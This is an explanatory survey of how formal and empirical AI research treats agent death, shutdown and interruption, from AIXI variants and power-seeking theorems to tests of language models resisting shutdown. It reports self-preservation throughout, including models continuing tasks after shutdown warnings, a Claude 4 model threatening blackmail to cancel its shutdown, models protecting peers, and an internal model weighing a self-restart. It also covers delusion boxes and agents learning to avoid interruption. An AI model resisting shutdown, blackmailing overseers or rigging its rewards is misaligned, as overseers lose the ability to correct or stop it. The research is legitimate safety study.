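The distinction matters for an agent that is meant to care about patients. Suppose the hospital robot's operators switch it off for good, and either a replacement takes over its deliveries or the wards go without medicine. The robot's history up to its last percept is the same either way, so a utility function over histories must assign both outcomes the same utility. A designer can therefore use utilities over finite histories to distinguish between ways of dying, but not between the things that might happen after a given death.

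One commenter on the dialogue recommended defining utility over a model of the world instead of over percepts. The agent could then find itself in the model, and its own destruction would be one event among others. It would still be difficult to write a utility function for any world that a program could describe. Bensinger himself proposes adding "bridge hypotheses", revisable beliefs about how physical states give rise to the agent's percepts. He presents the proposal informally and accepts that it could have worse flaws than AIXI.

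### Treating actions as part of the world

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine the most direct repair, their variant joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's mixture to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so that one program can account for both. Ordinary AIXI predicts percepts but does not model where its actions come from. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to someone playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen without believing that the game is simulating them.

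This makes some very simple environments hard to learn. Suppose each percept repeats the agent's last action as a 0 or a 1. Under ordinary AIXI's mixture, the probability of the resulting history never falls below some fixed positive value. Wyeth and Hutter show that under the joint mixture, this probability tends to zero along some infinite sequence of actions. The probability that the joint mixture assigns to the next percept being a copy never settles near 1.

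No computer could generate such a sequence, and the proof allows an adversary to choose it. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce one, so nobody knows whether it would behave well in ordinary environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adds that joint AIXI is probably not lower semicomputable, so its interaction with an environment may lie outside the hypotheses it considers.

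When the environment is deterministic and percepts keep arriving, Solomonoff normalisation repairs the failure, and the normalised probability of the correct percept tends to 1. The wrong percept's share of the forecast therefore vanishes after normalisation, so the original forecast must fall short of certainty because probability is missing from it. On the death interpretation, joint AIXI would keep returning to a substantial estimate of its risk of dying. Since the percept always arrives in this environment, the missing probability is, here at least, a fault in the predictor.

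Wyeth and Hutter view more favourably a version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. This puts the agent on the same level of computability as its environments, so it can consider hypotheses that contain agents like itself. A randomised algorithm can approximate this agent with increasing accuracy, although the ideal agent still has unlimited computing power. A related agent, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment and plans one step ahead.

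Predicting agents like oneself is only part of the anvil problem, since an anvil also damages the machine that carries out the policy. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) goes further by having the environment compute the agent. In its most extreme model, the agent is a collection of bits on the memory tape of the machine that runs its world. Death could then simply be the overwriting of those bits. Wyeth and Hutter think this model captures all the problems of having a body, but they doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

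### Agents whose code can change

A less drastic model of mortality keeps the agent's calculations outside the world but lets something alter its program. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) studies agents that can rewrite their own code in an environment that can read it. It introduces a test called the Simpleton Gambit. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, the agent can have more reward than it could get any other way, but only if it makes itself unable to take any action except a default one.

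A utility maximiser accepts the offer. If it has misjudged it, the agent receives little reward and cannot do anything about it. Mortality in this model means the agent no longer pursues its aim, but percepts can continue to arrive, so the agent may still be alive by the definitions of Martin and colleagues.

In the companion paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau also allow the environment to write the code. At each step the environment returns an observation and the program that will choose the next action, and an infinitely fast computer outside the world runs that program. They define a survival agent that receives a utility of 1 at each step where its code is the original and 0 otherwise.

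They then consider an ordinary reward maximiser that could also change its own inputs, using what they call a delusion box. If the agent gives a probability above $1/(2-\bar r)$ to having such a box, it programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Here $\bar r$ is the reward it expects without using the box. If $\bar r$ is 0.5, the threshold is 2/3.

From then on, the outside world can affect the agent's reward only by changing its code. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case where the code is either the original or a "simpleton" that makes the box output 0 forever. The best reward maximiser then receives a reward of 1 exactly when its code is intact, so it behaves just like the survival agent. Their argument covers this special case, and they expect similar behaviour in more realistic conditions.

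An agent rewarded for correct predictions would also use the box and protect its code, but using the box would stop it from observing the world. An agent that seeks knowledge would avoid the box, because it would learn little about the world from a box it had programmed itself. It would still protect its code, since it has to stay intelligent to keep learning, but survival alone wouldn't achieve its goal.

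Ring and Orseau's model also covers temporary deletion. In one of their environments, action 0 deletes the agent's program for one step, and the environment then restores it. The survival agent loses 1 unit of utility for the missing step. Once it considers this environment likely enough, it never takes action 0 again, even if the action later becomes harmless.

### Copies and slots

Software can also be in two places at once. Orseau (2014), in *The Multi-slot Framework*, models this with numbered slots, each of which is empty or holds one agent's program and memory. The environment interacts with all the agents in a fixed cycle:

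1. Every agent takes an action.
2. The environment decides which slots, if any, will receive a copy of each agent.
3. It makes all the copies at once, and every slot that receives no copy becomes empty.
4. Each agent now in a slot receives an observation.

An agent that stays in place counts as being copied from its slot to itself. An agent moves if it is copied only to another slot, and it dies if it is deleted without being copied elsewhere. Agents don't know their slot numbers, so two copies with the same history can only estimate which slot they are in.

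If an agent can be copied, its "future rewards" become ambiguous. Orseau lists many readings, including the rewards of the first copy, of all the copies, of the copy that does worst, and of every agent with the same history, even if it has a different ancestor. He develops two main kinds of agent, a copy-centred one that averages over all its copies and a slot-centred one that counts only what happens in one slot. In the static slot-centred version, the slot is fixed, which Orseau compares to a bank account. In the dynamic version, it is whichever slot the agent thinks it currently occupies.

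If a copy-centred agent knows which slot it is in and the environment is deterministic, its value after an action that produces $n$ copies is

$$V=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(r_j+\gamma V_j\right),$$

where $r_j$ is the next reward of copy $j$ and $V_j$ is the value of its future. With no copies, $V$ is zero, just as it is for death in the ordinary value formula. Orseau divides by $n$ because the number of copies might otherwise grow faster than discounting shrinks their rewards. He admits that giving every copy the same weight is arbitrary.

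*Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents* (Orseau, 2014) uses the framework for two thought experiments. In the first, the agent chooses whether to let the environment copy it into a second slot. In the second, it makes the same choice knowing that one of the two copies will later be deleted. We can work out an example from the value functions. Suppose every agent receives a reward of 1 at each step, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the agent knows it starts in slot 1.

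| What happens | Copy-centred agent | Slot-centred agent (slot 1) |
|---|---|---|
| It stays in slot 1 | 10 | 10 |
| It moves to slot 2 in one step | 10 | 0 |
| The environment copies it to slot 2 and keeps both | 10 | 10 |
| The environment copies it to slot 2 and deletes slot 1 one step later | 5.5 | 1 |

Both copies first receive a reward of 1. One of them then has a future worth 10 and the other has none, so the average is 5. Discounting this by 0.9 and adding the first reward gives the figure of 5.5. The copy-centred agent would agree to the procedure only if the second machine then gave a reward of more than 2 per step.

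This agent sees no loss in a direct move, but because of the equal weights it treats a one-step overlap between the two copies like a 50 percent risk of death. Under a rule that counted only copies with surviving descendants, it would see no loss in the overlap either.

The slot-centred agent regards both the move and the later deletion as its death, whatever happens to the copy in slot 2. Before the copying, the dynamic version knows it is in slot 1 and expects nothing after the deletion. After the copying, if both copies have seen the same things, each thinks it has an even chance of being in slot 2 and values its future at 5.

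Orseau constructs another environment in which copying resembles chance. At each step, the environment copies every agent into two slots and shows 0 to one copy and 1 to the other. Each agent sees what looks like a series of coin tosses, although every possible series is certain to occur in some slot.

### Stopping a program and restoring it from disk

If the hospital's technicians stop the robot's program on Friday and start it again on Monday, whether it died in between depends on the model and on what they load.

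| What the technicians load on Monday | Missing-percept definition | Survival agent | Copy-centred agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday's program and memory | No death | Loses 1 for each step of the stoppage | Continues |
| A backup from Wednesday | Friday's history ends | The same loss, if the code is unchanged | Friday's agent ends, and its copy continues |
| Friday's memory with new code | No death | Counts as dead from then on | Outside the model, which allows only copying |
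| Nothing, ever | Death | Dead from then on | Death |

The first row differs for the survival agent because its steps continue while it is off. If it looks 100 steps ahead, it loses a tenth of its utility from a stoppage of 10 steps, and a stoppage longer than 100 steps is as bad as permanent deletion. An agent whose steps are percepts loses nothing from either stoppage.

If operators stop an agent on Friday and restore Wednesday's backup on Monday, Friday's agent is dead on the missing-percept definition, because no further percept will extend its history, which includes two days that the backup lacks. The agent that starts on Monday continues from Wednesday's history instead. The backup doesn't help Friday's agent under the copy-centred formula either, because that formula counts only future copies and this one was made on Wednesday. Operators who restore an earlier version because a system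 has started to misbehave would think of this as a repair, but for the current agent it has the same value as permanent deletion.

The technicians could also edit the memory before loading it. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, point out that a real agent's memory is part of its environment, so the environment can change it. If the technicians delete the record of Friday's shutdown, the restored agent's recorded history no longer matches what happened. The definitions of Martin and colleagues don't cover this case, because their histories can only grow.

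The timing of a backup can matter too. If we treat the disk as a second slot and ignore the time the program spends there, saving the current state and stopping the program in the same step counts as a move, and a copy-centred agent loses nothing. If the program runs for one more step after the save, the formula halves the value of everything that follows.

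## The argument that capable agents will resist being switched off

An agent that knows its rewards can compare the value of being off with the value of carrying on. The best-known argument about off-switches concerns agents whose goals nobody knows in detail, and it claims that for most of them this comparison favours carrying on. It has four steps:

1. Most goals are easier to reach for an agent that keeps running.
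2. A capable agent notices this.
3. It therefore acts to prevent its own shutdown.
4. It does so even where shutdown matters most, for instance when its plans would lead to a catastrophe.

The informal version of the argument comes from Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) quotes the central passages. In 2008 Omohundro imagined a chess-playing robot that resists being turned off although nobody programmed it to. He described such drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, from 2012, is that certain means raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations. His list includes self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. The agent need not care about survival for its own sake. A hospital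 robot with six deliveries left has a reason to stay on only because it has to be on to make them.

Step 1 can't hold for every goal, because agents that receive only negative rewards and agents that seek shutdown are counterexamples. The claim is about most goals, so its defenders need a way to count goals.

### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, vary the reward function in a fixed Markov decision process where reward depends only on the state. Shutdown is an absorbing state, which they call a terminal state. The agent in their main theorem maximises its average reward over an endless run, which is the limiting case of no discounting. Rewards received along the way don't affect that average, so only the states where the agent ends up matter.

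Suppose the hospital robot is in a corridor. It can go to the pharmacy, the ward or the charging dock and stay there indefinitely, or it can switch itself off. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four states, one to each. Switching off is best only in the 6 where the off state has reward 4, so shutdown is best for a quarter of these reward functions.

The general proof pairs each reward function that makes the off state the best place to end up with one that swaps the rewards of the off state and the pharmacy. In the second function, the pharmacy has the higher reward, so shutdown is no longer best. No two reward functions that make shutdown best share a partner. Among all the rearrangements of a given set of rewards, shutdown can therefore be the single best option in at most half, which is what "tend to" means in the paper's title.

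Turner and colleagues apply the result to Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a "game over" state that shows the final configuration. A living player can reach thousands of other states or cycles of states and stay in them. Staying alive is therefore best for most reward functions, even though most of them do not resemble the game's usual score.

An agent's power in a state can be defined, roughly, as the reward per step it could obtain from there with the best policy, averaged over many reward functions. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a terminal state has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only get that state's reward. A state from which the agent can reach either of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws. In this sense, an agent that avoids shutdown keeps its power.

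"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" concludes that agents that maximize average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them, if physically possible. The theorem covers only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent observes fully. It also depends on a long horizon, since an agent that cares only about its next reward, choosing between the off state and one other, prefers each under half of the randomly drawn reward functions. In the Pac-Man example, the player walks into the terminal state, and no operator switches it off. To apply the theorem to an off-switch, a modeller has to include the operator in the environment and give the agent an action that changes what the operator does.

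### Swapping rewards after training

Designers don't choose reward functions at random, and training shapes what an agent learns to pursue. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore consider only the reward functions under which everything the agent did in training was optimal. They call these the training-compatible goal set and assume that the agent learns one of them at random.

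The game CoinRun shows why this set can contain more than the designers intended. During training, the agent received a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level, so the goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit that training. When experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

In the shutdown setting, the trained agent enters a new state where one action is certain to lead to a terminal state. The other actions lead to states it also never visited in training. Rearranging the rewards of unvisited states doesn't affect whether a reward function fits the training, so the swapping argument still works.

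Krakovna and Kramar let the terminal state pay its reward once, whereas a state to which the agent can keep returning pays on every visit. Let $r_{\text{off}}$ and $r_{\text{loop}}$ be the two rewards, and let $N$ be the expected number of visits to the loop, with later visits discounted. If the agent reaches the loop in one step and stays there, $N=1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma=0.9$. Now suppose that shutdown is optimal and that no reward is negative. Then

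$$\gamma\, r_{\text{off}}\ \ge\ \gamma\, N\, r_{\text{loop}}.$$

If shutdown is optimal and $N$ is greater than 1, $r_{\text{off}}$ must be larger than $r_{\text{loop}}$, leaving ties aside. Swapping the two rewards makes the loop worth $\gamma N r_{\text{off}}$ and shutdown worth only $\gamma\, r_{\text{loop}}$, so shutdown is no longer optimal.

Suppose the off state gives a reward of 8, the charging dock gives 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Shutdown is worth 7.2 and the dock is worth 4.5, so the robot switches itself off. If the two rewards are swapped, shutdown is worth 0.45 and the dock is worth 72, so the robot goes to the dock.

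With $n$ such loops, each reward function that favours shutdown has $n$ partners that don't. All the partners are different, because each swap puts the highest of these rewards in a different loop. The agent therefore avoids shutdown for at least $n/(n+1)$ of the training-compatible goals, or three quarters when there are three loops. More loops can qualify when there is less discounting. A loop two steps away qualifies only if $\gamma$ is above 1/2, because otherwise $N$ is at most 1.

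The proof fails if rewards can be negative. Suppose the off state gives a reward of −2 once and the dock gives −1 at every step. Shutdown then has a value of −1.8 and the dock −9. Swapping the two rewards changes these values to −0.9 and −18, so the robot switches itself off in both cases.

### What the off state pays

In both results, most goals favour staying on, but the off state has a different reward in each. Martin and colleagues' definition of death through missing percepts implies a third value, zero. The choice of reward changes how many goals favour staying on, even when the agent's options stay the same. The table shows this for the robot in the corridor, which has three alternatives to shutdown, all one step away. Rewards are independent and uniformly distributed over the range shown, and $\gamma$ is 0.9 where it matters.

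| Reward in the off state | Range of the random rewards | Share of draws for which shutdown is best |
|---|---|---|
| Random, paid at every step | Any | 1/4 |
| Random, paid once | 0 to 1 | 1/4,000 |
| Random, paid once | −1 to 1 | About 1/8 |
| Zero | −1 to 1 | 1/8 |
| Zero | 0 to 1 | None |
| Zero | −1 to 0 | All |

In the first row, the off state is one of four equal options. If its reward is zero and the other rewards are symmetric about zero, shutdown is best only when the other three are all negative, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. If the off state instead gives a random reward only once, the probability is almost the same, because a one-time reward is small compared with one the agent receives forever.

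The gap between the definitions widens with more alternatives. With ten loops, shutdown is best for 1 draw in 11 if its own reward is random and recurring, and for 1 in 1,024 if its reward is zero and the others are symmetric around zero. If the off state's reward stays at zero, shifting the other rewards also changes how often shutdown is best. Subtracting 0.5 from rewards between −1 and 1 makes each of them negative with probability 3/4, so with three loops, shutdown is best for 27 draws in 64 instead of 8 in 64.

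*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) represents shutdown as a set of "safe states" that the agent can't leave, and lets the modeller choose which states belong to the set. Suppose the designers accept three kinds of off state for the robot: parked in the corridor, parked at the dock and without power. If all three have random, recurring rewards and compete with three loops, some kind of shutdown is best for half of the draws. Broadening the definition of shutdown therefore makes shutdown look more attractive without changing the agent's goals.

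### From a count to a prediction

These fractions are probabilities only if agents acquire their goals in roughly the way the models sample them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more likely to specify some reward functions than others, and that designers usually try to specify good ones. Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent's goal is selected at random from the set of goals compatible with its training, which is one of the assumptions they would like later work to relax.

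Thorstad thinks this assumption makes their theorem irrelevant to current systems. He imagines a person who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time. She could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children, but having three bad options doesn't reduce her chance of walking away to a quarter, because she has learned from other cases that stealing is wrong. He argues that a trained model similarly represents general features of situations, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. An agent that has learned to honour requests to stop may likewise recognise a new one.

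This is a good objection to equal probabilities, but it doesn't show which lesson the agent has learned. In CoinRun, the agent had learned the wrong lesson, and that also carried over systematically to new levels. Thorstad accepts a related worry, that current training may include too few shutdown requests, but points out that this is an empirical claim that the theorem doesn't support.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts random goals for the sake of argument and still finds little support for step 3. He imagines a superintelligence, Sia, whose desire function assigns a number to every complete way the world could be. He draws this function at random and asks which option Sia is likely to choose in a given decision. He concludes that we shouldn't give better than even odds that she will choose to promote her survival. He does find that she is biased towards options that leave less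 to chance, preserve her present desires and offer her more choices later.

The corridor example is consistent with this. If the dock were the only alternative to the off state, and both had random rewards, shutdown would be best in half of the draws. The share falls to a quarter only because a robot that stays on can pick the best of three places. The bias comes from the number of later choices, and Gallow emphasises that having more choices is different from surviving. For example, a robot locked in a cupboard survives but has nothing to choose between.

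He also points out that having something can be useful for most goals even when trying to get it is not, a distinction missing from informal versions of the argument. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, yet few try to become one, because trying takes time and may fail. Likewise, an agent whose goal is to bring someone milk as soon as possible would only delay the milk by first securing its own power supply.

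Clark replies that his own version needs no random draw. If a goal takes time, the nature of the goal means that an agent shut down earlier achieves less of it. This applies to the hospital robot's deliveries but not to goals that shutdown would serve. He concedes that the argument gives only the direction of an incentive, not its strength, so it doesn't predict what an agent will do. The agent might also lower its risk of being shut down by complying with its operators or making itself indispensable, and which it chooses depends on the drawbacks of each.

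Some critics question the reasoning behind the thesis. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and examines whether existing accounts can support its conclusions about danger. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, the argument that an agent will resist having its goals changed is weaker than the argument that it will resist being switched off.

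### The step to catastrophe

The robot in Omohundro's example needs only one goal, winning at chess, to have a reason to resist being switched off. Thorstad argues that agents are likely to have many goals, and that a reason to survive for the sake of one goal doesn't determine what an agent will do when it weighs them all. A robot that wants to deliver medicine and also to respect the nurses' wishes has reasons both to obey and to carry on when a nurse tells it to stop. To predict its choice, we need to know how much weight it gives each goal.

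The gap is larger at step 4, because a catastrophe would frustrate many goals. If continuing the deliveries would burn down the hospital, a robot that cares only about deliveries already has a reason to stop. For the argument to reach catastrophes, the agent must either place no value on human welfare and the other things a catastrophe would destroy, or have something that outweighs them. Thorstad accepts that someone might defend such a premise, but it doesn't follow from the claim that survival is useful for a wide range of goals. (Elliott Thornley derives resistance to shutdown from axioms about preferences instead, and Thorstad finds the same gap there.)

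His criticism does not refute the weaker claim that an agent could resist shutdown because of an unfinished task, even if it would not cause a catastrophe to finish it. Experimenters can test for this narrower behaviour.

### Language models with unfinished work

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish tested whether language models resist shutdown in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026). By Thorstad's account, they gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, each model received a warning that its next request for a problem would shut it down. They counted a run as resistance if the model still went on to answer later problems.

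OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the user also instructed them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of runs when told to comply even if shutdown interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2 percent only when it was told that shutdown had priority over every other instruction.

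*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a Google DeepMind follow-up by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, suggests that the models' instructions often left it unclear which one mattered more. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar environment, with 1,000 runs per condition. Under their stricter measure, the model complied only if its very next action triggered the shutdown, so stopping to save its results counted as non-compliance.

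| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance that it must comply | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes precedence, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and told that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The last three conditions also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. No failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent, so the results don't show that resistance is impossible. The researchers expect that it could return in a modified environment. Some resistance remained when they used the clarified instructions written by Palisade Research, which created the original test.

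The effect of the wording is evidence against a strong desire to survive, because a model with such a desire should have resisted most when it learned that it would be wiped. All three models also complied when shutdown came after the task. This is consistent with resisting only to finish the task, since a model with that motive has no reason to stay on once it has given its answers.

In the online discussion below the report, one participant argued that this is what the instrumental argument predicts. They said the models recognised that staying on would help them finish, and acted on that reason unless a clear instruction outweighed it. Another participant replied that such reasoning about a single task is "narrow" instrumental convergence, and is not evidence that training produced a general tendency to stay on regardless of the task. The first participant saw no real difference, because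 a more capable model could apply the same reasoning to more tasks.

They largely agree about what happened but disagree about how it will generalise. The experiments support steps 1 to 3 for a model that has a task and no clear instruction to stop. They don't show which goals, if any, a model would protect if it were clearly told to stop.

Thorstad argues against drawing further conclusions from the work of Schlatter and colleagues because no model's continued operation would have caused serious harm, it was one study of one task, and most of the resistance came from Grok 4. An earlier test had higher, though fictional, stakes. Thorstad recounts that Anthropic's Claude 4 found emails implying that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 pm. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

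### Shutdown requests with a signature

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested newer models on a wider range of work. They cut off a recording of an agent at work, inserted a request to shut down and asked a model to respond. The recordings came from SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software), Terminal-Bench 2 (tasks on a command line) and SWE-chat (conversations between developers and coding agents). They ran 63,000 tests, covering every combination of seven models, 150 recordings, six versions of the request and ten cut-off points.

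The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first ask a controller to check the request's digital signature. The check matters because a model that reads "stop" in a file may be right to ignore it. Overall, non-compliance (postponing, refusing or carrying on with the task) occurred in 0.8 percent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat.

The researchers also ran the two benchmarks without the signature check. In a separate test, they planted 32 shutdown requests per model in the data each model read while working. The correct response was to keep working.

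| Model | Non-compliance, SWE-chat, with check | Non-compliance, Terminal-Bench, with check | Non-compliance, Terminal-Bench, no check | Stopped by a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.1% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.8% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
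| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0% | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored 23 percent of genuine requests and almost every planted one without the check, but complied with every genuine request on the same benchmark when the check was available. It had therefore probably ignored many of the earlier requests because it distrusted the sender. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem of stopping for nearly anyone. Grok 4.6 almost always complied when it could check the request, so Grok 4's resistance in the mathematics test was not a permanent feature of xAI's models.

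Distrust doesn't explain all of the non-compliance. On SWE-chat, 61 percent of the non-compliant responses, or roughly 180 responses out of 21,000, came after the controller had confirmed the signature. Some of these may be harmless, because 18.5 percent of all non-compliant responses on SWE-chat accepted the request in words but chose the option to postpone.

Many of the stated reasons concern unfinished work. Biyani and colleagues used another model to sort them, and it labelled 12 percent of non-compliant responses on SWE-bench, 22 percent on Terminal-Bench and 26 percent on SWE-chat as putting the task first. In another 14 percent on SWE-bench, the model claimed to be nearly finished. In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed the signature but still postponed shutting down, because its repair was complete but not yet submitted. A warning about the token budget, the limit on how much text the model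 may process, sometimes had the opposite of its intended effect, as when Kimi took it as a reason to hurry. These labels describe what the models wrote, and the researchers don't treat them as proof of what caused the behaviour.

If agents fail to comply because their work is unfinished, cancelling the task should remove the cause. The message that the task had been cancelled did produce the least non-compliance in all three sets of recordings. On SWE-chat the rate was 0.3 percent, against 2.7 percent for a direct order to stop. But a message that a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt produced a nearly identical rate there, 0.4 percent, without cancelling the task.

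Placing the request later in the recording had mixed effects on non-compliance. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's non-compliance rose from 1.6 percent near the start to 6.1 percent near the end, when more responses included a claim that the task was almost done. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's fell from 21.6 to 2.9 percent as its responses showed less suspicion of the request.

The test provides only limited evidence about the instrumental argument. An agent that persuaded its operators never to ask for a shutdown would get a perfect score. The goals also came from the instructions, so the results don't show how a model would protect a goal acquired in training. And the models may have recognised that they were being tested. Two other models, asked to judge the recordings, rated the benchmark material as very likely to be an evaluation even before the shutdown request appeared. But they rated SWE-chat,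 with the request included, about as likely to be an evaluation as transcripts of real use.

### What "shutdown" means in these tests

Few of these experiments match the formal definitions of death. In the mathematics test, the threatened shutdown would end the model's current session, and no further percepts would arrive in it. This is semimeasure-death if we identify the agent with that one history. However, the model's weights would remain on a server and keep producing answers in other sessions. The warning that Gemini would be wiped and replaced described something closer to death in the full sense, but nothing was going to be wiped, and in many of its recorded thoughts the model raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of a puzzle.

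*ShutdownMod* is closer to the model of Soares and colleagues, because shutdown is an action the agent chooses. Biyani and colleagues note that choosing it doesn't establish that a process has stopped permanently. The requests also don't specify whether anyone will restart the agent. The difference matters if models resist to finish their work, because a pause that preserves the agent's memory does little harm to a task without a deadline, while a permanent stop ends it.

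Other researchers measure only what a model writes about being shut down:

- *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) has a small model choose between the words KEEP and STOP, and warns that choosing KEEP doesn't demonstrate a motive to survive.
- *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) uses a judge that classifies how strongly a reply resists the announced shutdown, whatever its tone.
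- *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) trains models to argue for their own continuation, then averages their scores over 36 scenarios of shutdown, replacement, migration, lockout and deactivation.

An average of that kind combines events that a formal model would treat separately. A program that migrates keeps running on another machine, and one that is locked out still receives percepts but can do less. Not every kind of resistance fits the instrumental argument, either. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes models that protect other models from shutdown, often without any explicit incentive. Switching off another model doesn't end the protector's own run, so the protector's survival can't be the direct reason.

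*得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report on a disclosure by OpenAI, describes an internal model that was working as a researcher's assistant when it read in a chat that a system update would shut down its instance. The model considered arranging its own restart, but instead saved notes for a handover, warned the researcher about the interruption and asked for a missing access key. Once it had the key, it moved itself to the new environment. In Orseau's terms, the old instance was about to disappear but the work continued in another slot, so the model had prepared for a move rather than an end. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that this was not yet misalignment, but that a model which considers and prepares for its shutdown could make other incidents of misalignment more serious.

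## Interruptions that an agent does not learn to avoid

An agent can also learn to resist its operators if they repeatedly interrupt it and let it resume. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) ask how to build an agent that learns its task from this experience without also learning to avoid or seek interruptions.

### A robot that learns to stay indoors

In their example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes inside for a reward of 0.6 or carry in boxes from outside for a reward of 1, which the designers set higher because that job matters more. But it rains half the time, and when it rains an operator shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it gets no reward. Going out therefore earns an average reward of 0.5, which is less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay inside. The operators still want the boxes as much as before and never meant to discourage the robot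 from going out.

Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's data can introduce a bias of its own, so it is not a general solution. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme case, in which every record of reaching a certain state is deleted and the agent treats that state as unreachable. Armstrong had earlier proposed giving the agent compensatory rewards instead.

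### Interruption as a change of policy

Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to make the interruption a temporary change in the robot's own policy. When the signal arrives, the robot itself starts to follow a different rule, such as "go indoors". The learning algorithm then sees a robot that chose to go indoors and received nothing for it, which is true and does not count against carrying boxes. An interruption scheme has three parts:

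- The initiation function $I(h)$ gives a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the history $h$ calls for an interruption. It might respond to the edge of a cliff or to a signal from an operator's remote control.
- The interruption policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ chooses the actions during an interruption.
- The bound $\theta_t$, also between 0 and 1, limits the probability that the agent obeys at step $t$.

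The interruption operator combines them with the agent's ordinary policy $\pi$, called the base policy:

$$\text{INT}^{\theta}(\pi)(a\mid h)=\theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid h)+\big(1-\theta_t I(h)\big)\,\pi(a\mid h).$$

Suppose an operator has pressed the button, so $I(h)=1$, and $\theta_t$ is 0.9. The robot goes indoors with probability 0.9 and otherwise acts as it would have if the button had not been pressed.

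The button is therefore designed to fail one time in ten. An agent that always had to stop in a certain situation could never find out what else it might do there, so it could not learn the best policy. Orseau and Armstrong require $\theta_t$ to rise to 1, which makes the button fully reliable only in the limit. They stress that $\theta_t$ and $I$ belong to the agent and not to its environment, so $\theta_t$ is not the chance that someone presses the button.

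The scheme also needs an override that the agent could have carried out itself, such as driving indoors. In the original story, an operator picks the robot up and carries it in. None of the robot's own actions would do this, so the designers would have to record it as if the robot had driven.

### What safe interruptibility requires

Let $h_t$ be the history that the interruptible agent has produced by step $t$, and suppose that the interruptions then stop for good. Roughly, the base policy $\pi$ is safely interruptible if its value from that point approaches the best value that any policy could achieve:

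$$\max_{\pi'}V^{\pi'}_{\mu}(h_t)-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t)\;\longrightarrow\;0\quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

This has to hold for every initiation function and every interruption policy, given a suitable sequence $\theta_t$ that rises to 1. As with asymptotic optimality, there is also a weak version that concerns only the average gap. Both values are calculated without future interruptions, even though the history contains past ones, so an agent must act as if it would never be interrupted again to meet the definition.

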